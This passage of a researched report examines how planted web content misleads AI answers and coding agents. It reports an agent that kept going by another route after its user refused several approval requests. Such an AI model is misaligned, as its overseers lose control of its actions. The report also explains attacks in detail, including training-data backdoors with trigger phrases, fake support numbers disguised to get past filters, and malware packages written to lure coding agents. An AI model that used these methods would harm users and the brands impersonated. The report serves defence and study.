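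Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider then tried to displace Germain by publishing an article that ranked her first, but the AI tool kept naming him. He guesses that his claim had more coverage by then, including his own BBC article, which repeated the claim to say that it was false. If he is right, exposing a planted claim can also make an AI tool more likely to repeat it, at least when the tool counts mentions regardless of their content.

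One case suggests that obscure subjects aren't the only ones at risk. In August 2026, AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* reported that DuckDuckGo's AI search summary had once stated that Donald Trump had died of rabies. The article attributed this to groups that try to fill AI systems with misinformation, and described one on Reddit with 46,000 followers. Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* covered the same error. Few people have had more written about them than Trump, but until then nobody had much reason to publish a page saying that he hadn't died of rabies, so that question may have been a data void within a well-covered subject. This one case doesn't show how often such groups succeed, because their failures don't make the news.

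The experiments suggest that novel and obscure subjects are much more exposed than well-covered ones. In the most direct comparison, which covered just two topics, eight services cited the made-up concept and only three cited the opinion. The results on supplements point the same way. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) also describes a shopping test in which smaller brands seemed the most likely to lose their place to scam sites. The results for the restaurant and the rabies claim suggest that questions are safest when many pages answer them directly and in the same way, whether or not the subject is famous.

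### Planting content in training data

In the tests by Liu and Zhang and their colleagues, the systems found the false content by searching. Reading a page to answer a question didn't change the model itself, so the false answers should eventually stop if the page disappears. Planted content can also enter a model's training data. The model may then repeat it without searching or giving a link, and the effect can last until the developer retrains or replaces the model. This method takes longer, because the text can have no effect until a developer has collected it and trained a model on it.

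Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented an eye condition called bixonimania. In early 2024, she uploaded two fake studies of it to a preprint server, where researchers share papers before other experts have reviewed them, according to a passage from *Nature* in Mind Matters' *AI chatbots fronted a fake eye disease and told everyone about it*. Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether AI Knew It Was Fake* reports that people who later described sore, itchy eyes and pink eyelids to a chatbot such as ChatGPT might be told they had bixonimania.

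A chatbot could have found the fake studies in a web search or learned of the disease in training. To tell which, researchers would need to turn off web search and compare models whose training data ended before the upload with models whose data ended after it.

"Kyloren syndrome", another false disease, is a clearer example of retrieval. It is named after a Star Wars character and comes from a parody of a scientific paper. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overview confidently presents made-up disease as medical fact* compares three services. Google's summary presented the disease as real and cited the paper as its source. ChatGPT's search function identified the paper as satire, and Perplexity didn't cite it. All three could access the paper, so the outcome depended on how each service selected and interpreted it.

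In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested how much planted text it takes to affect a model through training. They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns), and mixed a small number of altered documents into the training text. The altered documents taught the models to produce gibberish in response to a trigger phrase.

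In this experiment, about 250 documents were enough for the attack to work at every model size, while 100 were not reliably enough. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up a far smaller share of its training text. This result contradicted many researchers' assumption that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the training text, which would make larger models harder to attack.

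The models in the experiment learned to malfunction when a trigger phrase appeared and to behave normally otherwise. The experiment didn't test whether 250 web pages can make a model repeat a falsehood, though the result is sometimes read that way. An ordinary user would be unlikely to type the trigger, and anyone who did would see at once that something had gone wrong. To mislead people, a planted falsehood would have to come up in reply to ordinary questions and look like a normal answer.

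Also, no other document taught the model what should follow the trigger, so in this respect the trigger resembles the made-up concept more than the opinion. A false claim about a well-covered subject would have to outweigh the true statements in the training data, so the number of documents needed might grow with the amount of true text. The researchers left open whether the constant number would hold for larger models or for more complex behaviour than gibberish.

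## Fraud and propaganda aimed at AI answers

Outside the laboratory, people plant content to take money, steal passwords and spread propaganda. Documenting what they publish is easier than showing whether they wrote it for AI systems or for human readers. AI search services find pages through search engines, so a page that criminals built to deceive people using Google can also turn up in a chatbot's answer by accident. The victim loses just as much either way. But if most scam pages reach AI answers by accident, they could appear more often once scammers start targeting AI systems deliberately.

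### Fake support numbers

In September 2026 three Israeli security researchers, Dan Lasker, Ariel Simon and Naor Haziz, described a campaign that the company Vigilance Security named Dark Sourcery. A traveller with a cancelled flight might ask ChatGPT or Google how to reach the airline and get a phone number that belongs to scammers. According to Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026), the call centre sounds professional and offers to do what the caller wants, but charges far more than the official price. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские специалисты выявили кампанию внедрения фальшивых контактных данных в ИИ-платформы* (2026) adds that the call centres also steal login details, and that AI answers contained fake email addresses, login pages and software updates.

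The scammers published this material in posts, reviews, support pages and especially PDF files. They used sites that let anyone post, such as Medium, YouTube and GitHub Pages, and also the sites of governments, universities and charities. Many of the texts concern emergencies, such as a blocked bank account or a missing refund, when people are likely to call immediately without looking for the company's own page. The researchers found tens of thousands of malicious pages and attacks on the customers of 374 brands, including Delta, Lufthansa, Airbnb and Chase.

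The researchers' software collected answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews, along with the pages behind them. It flagged an attack when an answer contained a wrong phone number, link or email address from a page apparently created to spread false information. Intent is therefore inferred from the page, but the inference is easy to accept when a university's website hosts a false number for an airline. The software found attacks involving 374 brands, but that count doesn't show how often a customer who asks will get a false number.

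There is fairly good evidence that these scammers had AI systems in mind. According to both accounts, they used generative engine optimization (GEO), writing and placing web content so that AI systems are more likely to cite it. They also disguised phone numbers in ways that got past filters but left the numbers readable to AI systems. This isn't conclusive, because people can read the disguised numbers too. Gizmodo points out that con artists have planted fake customer service numbers in Google's results for years, and a page that ranks well in a search engine has a better chance of reaching an AI answer.

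Aurascape (2025), a security company, had described a very similar scheme nine months earlier, which it believed was the first of its kind. It also used fake airline numbers on government and university sites, blogs, YouTube descriptions and Yelp reviews. The two reports may partly describe the same scammers, so they are weak evidence that several groups are at work. Graphika's *Dial F for Fraud* describes a crueller version, in which scammers target people who are trying to report fraud and may already have lost money. The scammers' numbers appeared in search results for Apple Pay, Venmo and Cash App support, and AI summaries could present them as key contacts.

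When the researchers reported Dark Sourcery to OpenAI, the company closed the report because the findings were "not reproducible". The researchers themselves stressed that the same question didn't produce the false answer every time. This makes such an attack harder to confirm, but it can still do a lot of harm. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an answer contains a scammer's phone number 2% of the time. An investigator who asks the question 20 times has a chance of

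0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

of never seeing it. But if 10,000 customers ask, about 200 of them will get the number. To check a report like this, a company would have to ask the question hundreds of times or examine the planted pages directly.

### Fake shops

In September 2026, Podqi, a company that protects brands from counterfeiters, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity the same shopping questions about 151 brands, from Lululemon and Birkenstock to much smaller ones. The questions included which websites are best for buying a brand and whether it ships internationally (Landymore). Antipov (2026), in *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины*, reports that risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's, or about 9% of all 6,795 answers.

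These figures include answers that mentioned a site only to warn against it. The last column of the table is Podqi's breakdown multiplied by the overall rate of 9%.

| What the answer did with the risky site | Share of answers with a risky site | Approximate share of all answers |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended it as a place to shop | 57% | 5% |
| Mentioned it without a warning | 34% | 3% |
| Advised against it | 9% | 1% |

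About one answer in 20 therefore recommended a risky site. In one such answer, Perplexity called an unrelated site the official Stüssy shop and guaranteed that its goods were authentic. ChatGPT gave the most warnings, in 24% of its answers with a risky site. If the three services gave equal numbers of answers, the other two could have given warnings in only about 3% of theirs.

"Risky" covers shops that impersonate a brand, suspected sellers of counterfeits and abandoned domains. An abandoned domain may be harmless today, but if chatbots already recommend it, a scammer who acquires it would get its visitors, as with a phantom domain. The 9% therefore doesn't measure how often shoppers meet a working fraud. Podqi also wrote the questions itself and did not observe real purchases, so its results don't show how many people followed a link or lost money.

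The risk depended on the question, as it did in the experiments with planted content. Risky sites appeared in 16% of answers to questions about regional shops and international delivery, and some chatbots invented regional shops for brands that have none. Risky sites came up about half as often for well-known brands as for small ones. The overall rate fell from 12% in Podqi's first round to 7% in its second, within the same month. The services may have improved, but the loss of a few scam sites might also explain much of the fall, because one site can appear in many answers.

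Netcraft's *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* reports a much lower rate. Researchers asked AI search assistants how to reach brands' online accounts and services, in words that real users might choose, and 1.7% of the 2,905 answers contained malicious links. These links led to sites that attackers already controlled, not to addresses the assistants had invented. Only 0.28% of the individual links were malicious, but an answer contained about seven links on average, which made it more likely that at least one was malicious.

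Two differences probably explain most of the gap between 1.7% and 9%. Netcraft counted only malicious links, while Podqi also counted sellers of suspected counterfeits and domains that nobody was using. A brand usually has one login page, but many legitimate shops may sell its products, so an unfamiliar seller stands out less. Perplexity did worst in both tests.

Neither test shows that anyone built these sites to target AI answers. Fake shops can also find customers without a chatbot recommending them. In North Yorkshire Council's *Increase in shoppers being duped by AI ‘High Street’ scams* (2026), for example, trading standards officers warned about fake sites that used AI-generated pictures of shopfronts and smiling customers to pass as British retailers.

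### The shops that outlived a brand

In June 2026 Ask Silver, a British service that checks suspected scams, reported that ChatGPT was linking to clones of the websites of Russell & Bromley, which sold shoes and bags, and Dunelm, which sells home furnishings. In one test, described in Retail Gazette's *Scam warning as fake retailer websites appearing in ChatGPT search results* (2026), Ask Silver asked ChatGPT for popular Russell & Bromley bags. ChatGPT replied with products, prices and links, some of which led to fake shops offering discounts of up to 80%. The clones take orders, deliver nothing and steal the buyer's payment details, according to TechSpot's *PSA* (2026).

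*‘Poisoned’ AI models recommending scam websites to consumers*, a press release from the British consumer protection body National Trading Standards, uses Ask Silver's data to claim that these scam sites get hundreds of visitors a day through AI recommendations. If accurate, that would be unusually direct evidence that AI answers bring scammers business. But normally only a site's operator can see exactly where its visitors come from, and the press release doesn't explain how Ask Silver counted them.

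The press release also attributes the recommendations to criminals who "poison" models by inserting documents into their training data. It relies on the 250-document experiment, which taught models to produce gibberish and did not involve shops. Ask Silver said only that poisoning was possible.

A web search is a simpler explanation. ChatGPT presented the fake shops as sources with links, as it does when it has searched the web. OpenAI responded by removing the sites from its search index, which would not erase anything the model had learned in training. The scammers had also found an unusually good data void. Russell & Bromley went into administration in January 2026, and the retailer Next bought the brand. Anna Jones of Ask Silver told reporters that the company no longer had an official website but that customers would still be looking for one. The clones could therefore appear in search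 results without a genuine Russell & Bromley site above them, an advantage they would also have had in an ordinary search engine.

This doesn't explain the Dunelm clones, since Dunelm still has a website. It is hard to say how much the missing site mattered without knowing how often ChatGPT linked to each set of clones.

### Packages written for coding agents

Slopsquatters have to learn which package names models invent, but attackers can also publish malware under any name and persuade coding agents to choose it. The security company ReversingLabs describes one such campaign, PromptMink, in which the attackers wrote package documentation to appeal to coding models. It attributes the campaign to Famous Chollima, a North Korean state hacking group. The attackers want access to cryptocurrency wallets.

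The attackers use two packages. The first is a lure that looks like a useful tool for cryptocurrency software. It depends on the second, which contains the malware. A developer or agent who inspects only the first package may therefore find nothing wrong. ReversingLabs thinks this separation is probably why the campaign has succeeded.

One of the malicious packages, `@validate-sdk/v2`, has been on npm since October 2025. Its functions appear to encode and validate data, but they also send any passwords and keys they find to the attackers. In February 2026, the package became a dependency of a program that trades cryptocurrency on its own. The record of that change names Anthropic's Claude Opus as a co-author, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious npm Dependency Linked to AI Assisted Commit Targets Crypto Wallets*. ReversingLabs reports that the trading program then ran the malicious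 code, which gave the attackers access to the user's wallets.

This case comes closer than any slopsquatting investigation to showing a model's role in an actual compromise. But the co-author line shows only that Claude took part in the change, not whether the model chose the package or a developer asked for it by name.

ReversingLabs also concludes that Famous Chollima's packages have fooled coding agents more often than people. Establishing this would require knowing whether a person or an agent made each installation, which npm's download counts don't record. The packages' documentation is better evidence of what the attackers intended than of how well it worked, but even as evidence of intent it should be treated with some caution. Clear, detailed documentation also appeals to people, and this group generates its packages with language models, which would produce plenty of it even if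 the attackers weren't aiming for it.

The attackers have put in a lot of effort. SC Media reports more than 300 package versions over seven months, although one package can have many versions. The security company Panther found nine new packages from PromptMink and related North Korean campaigns in the first eight days of May 2026, a faster pace than in April.

A package like this would pass many of the checks that catch invented names, because it exists, has documentation, and may have been on the registry for months before the agent finds it.

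### The Pravda network and "LLM grooming"

Fraudsters need the user to call a number, visit a shop or install a package, but propagandists could gain something as soon as an AI system repeats their claim, even if nobody opens the link.

The best-known suspected case is the Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish pro-Russian material in many languages. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a non-profit that studies disinformation, estimated that the network published at least 3.6 million articles a year. The project said that the sites had few human readers and were awkward to use, and suggested that so many articles might instead be meant for AI systems, which would find them on the web or learn from them in training. It called this "LLM grooming".

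That suspicion is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weak. The operators may have wanted to fill search results and social media with links, or to use large numbers to impress whoever pays them. Automated copying also takes so little effort that they may not have needed a clear plan.

Two studies from 2025 tried to measure the effect on chatbots. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, published the first in March. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues published the second, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*. Their results look very different at first:

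| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots tested | 10 | 4 |
| Answers that repeated disinformation | 33% | 5% |
| Answers that referred to the suspect sites | 12% (56 of 450) | 8% |

The gap is much smaller for references to the sites than for repeated falsehoods. A chatbot can cite a Pravda article to dispute it, and Alyukov and colleagues found that most answers that referred to such sites flagged them as unverified or disputed.

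The way NewsGuard worded its questions probably accounts for much of the 33%. NewsGuard took 15 false claims that the network had spread and asked about each in three ways. One prompt was neutral, one assumed the claim was true, and one asked for help spreading it. Models often accept a false premise, as the tests with non-existent packages showed, so the second and third prompts should produce more falsehoods than the first. Hypothetically, a chatbot that repeated the claim for 10% of neutral prompts, 25% of leading ones and 65% of malicious ones would average 33%. Someone who asks for propaganda and receives it has found a weakness in the chatbot but has not been misled.

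An older NewsGuard audit suggests that the figure isn't specific to the Pravda network. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, reports that in 2024 ten leading models repeated narratives from another Russian operation, Storm-1516, 31.75% of the time. That operation used sites posing as American local newspapers, such as the "Boston Times". NewsGuard's tests found nearly the same rate for both operations. The two may be equally good at reaching chatbots, or the rate may mostly reflect how chatbots handle prompts of this sort.

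Neither 2025 study estimates how often ordinary users encounter Russian propaganda, because both tested chatbots on subjects where it was known to exist. The lower rates that Alyukov and colleagues found also come from a small study of only four chatbots. Both studies found that chatbots sometimes cite these sites, and their conclusions differ mainly on how worrying that is.

Alyukov and colleagues think data voids explain the citations better than grooming does. References to the network were concentrated in answers to questions that reliable news outlets had hardly covered. This fits Liu and colleagues' comparison of a made-up concept with a well-covered debate.

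But the two explanations are compatible. A network that publishes millions of articles will fill many data voids, and it may do so on purpose. Citation patterns can show where planted content succeeds, but not why someone planted it. The explanation still matters for the response. Publishing reliable coverage can close a data void, whoever filled it first. If the network had instead changed what models learn in training, new coverage might take much longer to help. Neither study shows that this has happened, because links in an answer are evidence of retrieval rather than training.

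Better evidence of intent would have to come from the propagandists. In January 2025 John Mark Dougan, an American in Moscow whom NewsGuard has linked to the fake local newspapers, told a Russian audience that promoting Russian narratives could change AI worldwide. His remark shows that at least one propagandist has had the idea, but it isn't evidence of what the people who run the Pravda network intend.

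Other governments may be doing the same. Ynetnews' *From Russia to Iran* cites experts who name Russia and Iran as the leading manipulators of chatbots, partly by seeding the web with propaganda.

### Marketing

Ordinary companies also want AI systems to mention them, and they use some of the same methods as the Dark Sourcery scammers. Much of GEO is harmless or even helpful. For example, a hotel that states its opening dates clearly on its website helps chatbots answer correctly. It is more questionable for a company to publish a ranking of the best products in its field and put itself first, but readers can discount the ranking if they see who wrote it. They can't do that if the company posts the ranking under a false name, as if it came from a satisfied customer.

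An AI answer can turn the second case into the third. If a chatbot repeats a company's ranking without making clear who published it, the user may not know to discount it, even though the company hid nothing. Germain's hot-dog ranking worked this way, since someone who read it on his website might have found it suspicious.

A test by Ahrefs, which sells search marketing tools, shows that companies can also be victims. Ahrefs invented a brand, gave it an official page of questions and answers, and planted false stories about it elsewhere. The most effective was an article on the blogging site Medium that posed as an investigation. Ahrefs' *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results* reports that Gemini, Grok, Perplexity, Copilot and Google's AI Mode all gave this article more weight than the official page and repeated its false details about the founder and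 location. Another model repeated none of the falsehoods but didn't use the official page either.

Preferring an outside source can be reasonable, because companies have an incentive to flatter themselves and an independent investigation is often more reliable than a press page. The planted article was made to look independent, which exploited that preference. The brand was new and had almost no other coverage, so the test is another example of a data void, and a well-known company would probably be harder to misrepresent. Ahrefs also has a commercial interest in persuading companies to monitor what AI says about them.

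The overlap with marketing makes fraud harder to filter. An AI company can't exclude pages written to attract citations without removing many honest ones. It would have to judge whether each page is true and whether its author is who they appear to be.

### Who takes responsibility

The Dark Sourcery researchers reported their findings to Google, which replied that misleading AI answers were "out of scope" for its programme of rewards for security flaws. Spira and colleagues received similar replies about invented repository addresses. A reward programme is only one part of a company's security work, so Google may still act against scam pages in other ways. But excluding misleading answers from the programme gives outside researchers less reason to look for such attacks and no obvious place to report them.

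Most of the impersonated companies that the researchers contacted also declined to act. They argued that nobody had broken into their systems, so the problem was not their responsibility and they had no power to fix it. They have a point, because an airline doesn't control the university website that hosts the false number or the chatbot that repeats it. The university can delete the file, but it may not know it's there.

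Some companies respond to individual cases. Dunelm and Next work to have fake shops taken down, and OpenAI removed from its index the clones that Ask Silver had found. After Podqi's test, Google and OpenAI told reporters they were continuing to improve the accuracy of their answers and their protection against fraudulent sites. Perplexity, which had the worst result, pointed to its high scores in independent tests and conceded that no service is perfectly accurate.

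Removing one site at a time works best against a scammer who has only a few sites. In the Dark Sourcery campaign, thousands of new posts appeared every day, and archived copies kept supplying AI systems with false numbers after the originals were gone. Removing a site from OpenAI's index also only protects people who use OpenAI's products.

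## How people and AI agents check what a model tells them

Because companies remove false answers only case by case, much depends on how people check an answer before acting on it. Most people check, but irregularly, and the usual checks catch accidental errors better than attacks.

### How often people check

In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI at least once a month. Only 39 said they never verified a chatbot's answers, and only 14 said they always did. The most common methods were searching online, reviewing the chatbot's sources and seeing what other people had said. The least common were comparing several chatbots and asking the chatbot how confident it was.

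Browsing records suggest that people seldom open the sources that AI summaries cite. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* tracked 900 American adults in March 2025. When a Google results page had an AI summary, they clicked a link in the summary on 1% of visits. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary.

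The 1% measures how often people clicked a source link in a summary, which isn't the same as how often they check answers. Many searches don't matter enough to check, and someone who doubts a summary can run another search instead. Pew also reconstructed the summaries by repeating the searches in April and recorded at most three links from each, so it must have missed some clicks. But even if the true figure were several times higher, people would still rarely open a source.

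KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), a 47-country survey run with the University of Melbourne, found that 66% of employees who use AI have relied on its output at work without evaluating it. That figure combines 24% who did so only rarely with 42% who did so at least sometimes, which may be reasonable for tasks where a mistake would do little harm.

*Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, by Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, is the best-known early study of programmers. Participants who had an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those who didn't, and were more likely to believe their code was secure. The assistant ran on an early OpenAI coding model, so the result is weak evidence about the quality of code from current models.

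False confidence may also be less common now. Sonar, which sells tools for checking code, surveyed more than 1,100 professional developers for a 2026 report. It found that 96% did not fully trust AI-generated code, but only 48% always verified it before committing it (saving it to the project's record). Even a check before committing may be too late for a malicious package, because developers usually install the packages first to try the code.

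Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) studied 9,830 conversations with its model Claude. The share of conversations in which users checked facts was 3.7 percentage points lower when Claude produced something like a document or a program. Anthropic points out that these users may have tested the result elsewhere, for example by running the code. Running code is a sensible way to find ordinary bugs, but it helps an attacker who has registered a package that the code needs.

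### Citations, explanations and expressed doubt

A citation can reassure people who never open it. In *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025), 4,927 American adults saw AI search answers on topics such as gun control and vaccines. Some answers had valid references, some had invented references that didn't work, and some had none. References made people trust the answers more and more willing to share them, and invalid references had as much effect as valid ones.

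*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that citations raised trust even when the researchers had chosen them at random. Participants who checked the citations trusted the answers less. But participants chose whether to check, so some may have checked because they already distrusted the answer.

Both experiments measured what people said about their trust. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) measured whether people adopted a model's answer. The 308 participants received difficult factual questions with two possible answers, along with a response from a fictional AI model. The table shows how often participants submitted the same answer as the model.

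| What the response contained | When the model was right | When the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Participants accepted so many wrong answers partly because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong, so the differences between the rows are more informative. A fluent explanation made people more likely to accept an answer, whether it was right or wrong. Sources helped people accept right answers and reject wrong ones, although participants opened a source in only 22% to 28% of the cases where they had one.

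This benefit depended on honest sources. Kim and colleagues used only real, relevant pages, which were mostly accurate, and 45 participants wrote that they had overruled the model when a page contradicted it. A page written by an attacker would have supported the false answer, and opening it would probably have made people more likely to accept that answer. Even with these real pages, people felt surer about accepting or rejecting a wrong answer when the response listed sources. When the response included no explanation, adding sources raised their average confidence from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale.

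Participants also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. For example, a model said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave population figures showing that they don't. Contradictions are less likely to help people spot planted content, because a false page can be consistent and a model can summarize it accurately.

When a model expresses doubt, people become more cautious in general, but that doesn't necessarily help them spot errors. In Li and Aral's experiment, highlighting the passages a model was unsure of lowered trust in the whole answer. They write that highlighting has this effect whether the model's confidence is high or low. But everyone who saw highlighting saw some marks of low confidence, so the experiment can't show the effect of high-confidence marks alone.

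Warren and colleagues tested confidence labels, percentages and source labels on 5,151 people. These had small effects on first impressions, but the effects disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was correct. People also disagree about what a confidence score means. One person the researchers interviewed took high confidence to mean the chatbot had already verified the answer.

Even a score that accurately reported a model's confidence would be a poor defence against slopsquatting. A model that gives the same false package name nearly every time may well show high confidence in it, and that confidence doesn't depend on who has since registered the name.

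### What the usual checks establish

The standard advice, given for example in OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet*, is to verify that every package an AI suggests exists. On its own, this check does almost nothing to stop an attack in progress, because it passes if an attacker has registered the name, and if nobody has, the installation would have failed anyway. The check is more useful for keeping an unregistered package name out of shared instructions, where other people could still use it to install the package after an attacker registers it.

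*Slopsquatting* (Schipper, 2026) cites a study by Raj and Sahu in which half of the false recommendations that a detector flagged were packages already on PyPI. These were low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects, not necessarily malware, but a developer who checked only whether they existed would have accepted all of them.

The check can also reject correct code. Schipper looked up all 34 package names that his coding agents had tried to install in August 2026. The only one missing from the registries was a package he had written himself and never published. An early version of his script also mistook three ordinary English words for package names, and all three were registered, so the check would have passed them. This is a tiny sample from one developer.

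Opening a web address has the same weakness. A page that loads shows only that somebody runs a site there, and it may be a phishing site on a phantom domain. It is safer to contact the organisation using details that didn't come from the model, such as the phone number on a bank card. That isn't always possible, as Russell & Bromley's customers found when the brand had no official site.

Reading a cited source can reveal that the model misread the page or made up the claim. But it can't show whether an attacker planted the page, and in a data void there may be no independent source to compare the page with.

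### Asking a second model

A second opinion is valuable when the two advisers make different mistakes. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that two models each recommend a false package for 5% of questions. To keep the example simple, suppose also that each question has one right package and one tempting false one. A user asks both models and installs the package only if they agree. If *e* is the error rate and *s* is the chance that the second model gives the false name when the first has given it, the share of questions on which they agree on a false name is

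*e* × *s*.

If the errors are independent, *s* is the second model's ordinary error rate, 5%. If the models learned to make the same errors, *s* could be much higher, say 50%.

| | Independent errors (*s* = 5%) | Shared errors (*s* = 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Both give the right package | 90.25% | 92.5% |
| They disagree | 9.5% | 5% |
| Both give the false package | 0.25% | 2.5% |
| Share of agreed answers that are false | 0.28% | 2.6% |

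When the models' errors are independent, about one in 360 of the answers they agree on is false, compared with about one in 38 when they share errors. Models that share errors also agree more often (95% of the time against 90.5%), so a user would see fewer warnings even though agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is correct.

Even with shared errors, the second opinion in this example roughly halves the risk. Schipper therefore goes too far in citing the universal names, which all five of Churilov's models invented, as evidence that switching models doesn't help. The real value of *s* is still unknown, because Churilov measured how much the models' lists of invented names overlap, not how often two models give the same false name to the same question.

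A user who checks a package name by asking another model how to use the package has already supplied the name, and models readily accept a false name presented that way. Asking the original question again without mentioning the first answer is a better check.

When the models search the web, they can also give the same answer because they retrieved the same planted material, as with the made-up concept in Liu and colleagues' experiment. A user who consulted several AI search services might have taken their matching answers as independent confirmation that the concept was real.

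### The Softjourn engineer

Churchill (2026), in *Nearly one in five packages an AI names do not exist*, reports that in 2026 an engineer at the software company Softjourn avoided malware by looking at a package's history. A coding agent had suggested the package, which was unfamiliar to the engineer, and Softjourn required employees to check any package an AI recommended before installing it. The engineer opened the source on GitHub, saw that the repository was a few days old and had almost no downloads, and stopped. According to Churchill, a model had invented the name, and an attacker had registered it and filled the package with malicious code.

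If the account is accurate, it is the closest anyone has come to documenting a slopsquatting victim. Churchill did not investigate it and credits The Register and the Ukrainian site dev.ua. He doesn't name the package or say when this happened. He also doesn't explain how anyone knew that the code was malicious, or that a model had been inventing the name before the attacker registered it. If the attacker registered the name first, the agent might have found an ordinary malicious package in a search.

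The engineer's check was better than checking only that the package existed, because an attacker can create a package in minutes but can't make it old without waiting or taking over an existing one. In its security instructions, Berkeley Lab similarly tells AI agents to confirm that a new package matches the intended project and has plausible maintainers and download counts.

But a patient attacker can pass this check too. One of the malicious PromptMink packages had been on npm for about four months when it entered the trading program. *Someone tried to social engineer me via LinkedIn* describes a malicious repository with months of recorded changes and proper documentation. Download counts can mislead as well, as Lanyado's empty package showed. The check also raises false alarms, because every honest package is new at first, but a package that is a few days old and has no users still deserves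 suspicion.

### When approval becomes routine

The Softjourn engineer had a chance to stop because someone had to look at the name before anything ran. Using an agent may reduce that chance to a single approval request, or remove it entirely.

Sometimes the agent gets a package's name from a file that its user has never opened. Schneier's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* describes researchers who scanned 6,214 web domains belonging to defence contractors and large companies for files that websites publish to guide AI systems. On 120 sites, such a file pointed to a package or domain that nobody had registered. The researchers registered a few of these names and published packages that would contact their server when run. The first contact came within an hour. A user who checked where the agent had got the name would have found a genuine company's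 website.

Approval requests are meant to keep a person involved, but many people stop reading them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of incidents involving agents and files, and found that problems with human review contributed to 105. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request had told the user too little (some reports had both problems). Because the reports cover only incidents, they can't be used to estimate how often automatic approval causes harm. They do help explain why people choose it, since the alternative could be hundreds of requests in a session. At 200 requests a day, spending ten seconds on each would take more than half an hour.

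Those ten seconds might not help much. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most everyday requests show a single line with the raw command. For an installation, that line contains the package's name but not its age, its owner or what its code does. Rarer kinds of request usually come with more informative displays, such as a preview of the changes or a plan of the whole task.

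A long record of approvals is poor evidence that a user trusts the agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, attributes repeated approval partly to habit, fatigue and pressure to finish the work. Refusing a request may not stop the agent, either. One participant refused several requests, but the agent continued by another route, and the participant couldn't tell whether it was still within the limit.

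The companies that make agents know about this problem, which researchers call approval fatigue. Anthropic introduced an automatic mode in Claude Code partly to reduce it. But *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), which reviewed five commercial agents, found that the only alternative to approving actions by hand was often to have a second AI system check them, and users may have little or no control over that system. The second system may also make the same mistakes as the first.

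### Whether agents can check better

Agents could also do much of this checking better than people, because they don't get bored and can look up every package, compare its owner with the project's official site and read all of its code before installing it. The security company TrendAI describes Claude Code searching the web to confirm that a package is available before suggesting it. In the LinkedIn case, the developer was about to download the repository when an AI agent found a backdoor, a hidden way in for the attacker, among 300 lines of fake test comments. Few people would read that far in a stranger's project. Nobody else has confirmed the developer's account, but current models can certainly read code that closely.

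An agent can check every time, but that helps only if it does. Cursor's agent usually gave the right repository address when it searched first, but it often didn't search, and without a search the address was almost always wrong. A person can reasonably leave the checking to an agent that always does it, but an approval request rarely shows whether the agent has checked.

An agent that inspects a suspicious package also risks prompt injection from instructions inside it, which a person would probably recognize as a trick. An agent that checks only whether a package exists will make the same mistake as a careless person, but faster.

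## Technical defences and their limits

Software can check every answer a model gives without getting tired or falling into habits. But most of the defences researchers have tested only check whether a name exists, which is the same check a careless user would make.

This affects how to read their results, because most studies count a package name as invented only if the registry doesn't list it. Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that a model recommends 1,000 packages. It invented 50 of the names, and an attacker has registered two of those. A filter that blocks every unregistered name stops 48 installations, all of which would have failed anyway, and lets the attacker's two packages through. The measured error rate falls from 4.8% to zero, but just as many people install malware.

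The same filter is much more useful if it acts before the attacker does. If a model has already stopped suggesting a package name by the time an attacker registers it, the model won't send anyone to the attacker's package.

### Model makers

In their 2024 study, Spracklen and colleagues tested three ways to make small DeepSeek and CodeLlama models invent fewer package names. Retrieval looks up real packages that suit the question and adds them to the prompt. In self-refinement, the model judges its own package names and answers again if it rejects one, up to five times. For fine-tuning, the researchers trained the models further on 560,000 valid answers from the main experiment.

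| Invented share of packages | No defence | Retrieval | Self-refinement | Fine-tuning | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 16.14% | 12.24% | 13.04% | 2.66% | 2.40% |
| CodeLlama | 26.28% | 13.40% | 25.51% | 10.27% | 9.32% |

Fine-tuning reduced false package names the most, but it made the models worse at programming. DeepSeek's score on the HumanEval test fell from 51.4% to 25.3%, and CodeLlama's from 19.6% to 16.4%. Few developers would accept a loss as large as DeepSeek's in exchange. Self-refinement hardly helped CodeLlama, which tends to classify any package name as valid.

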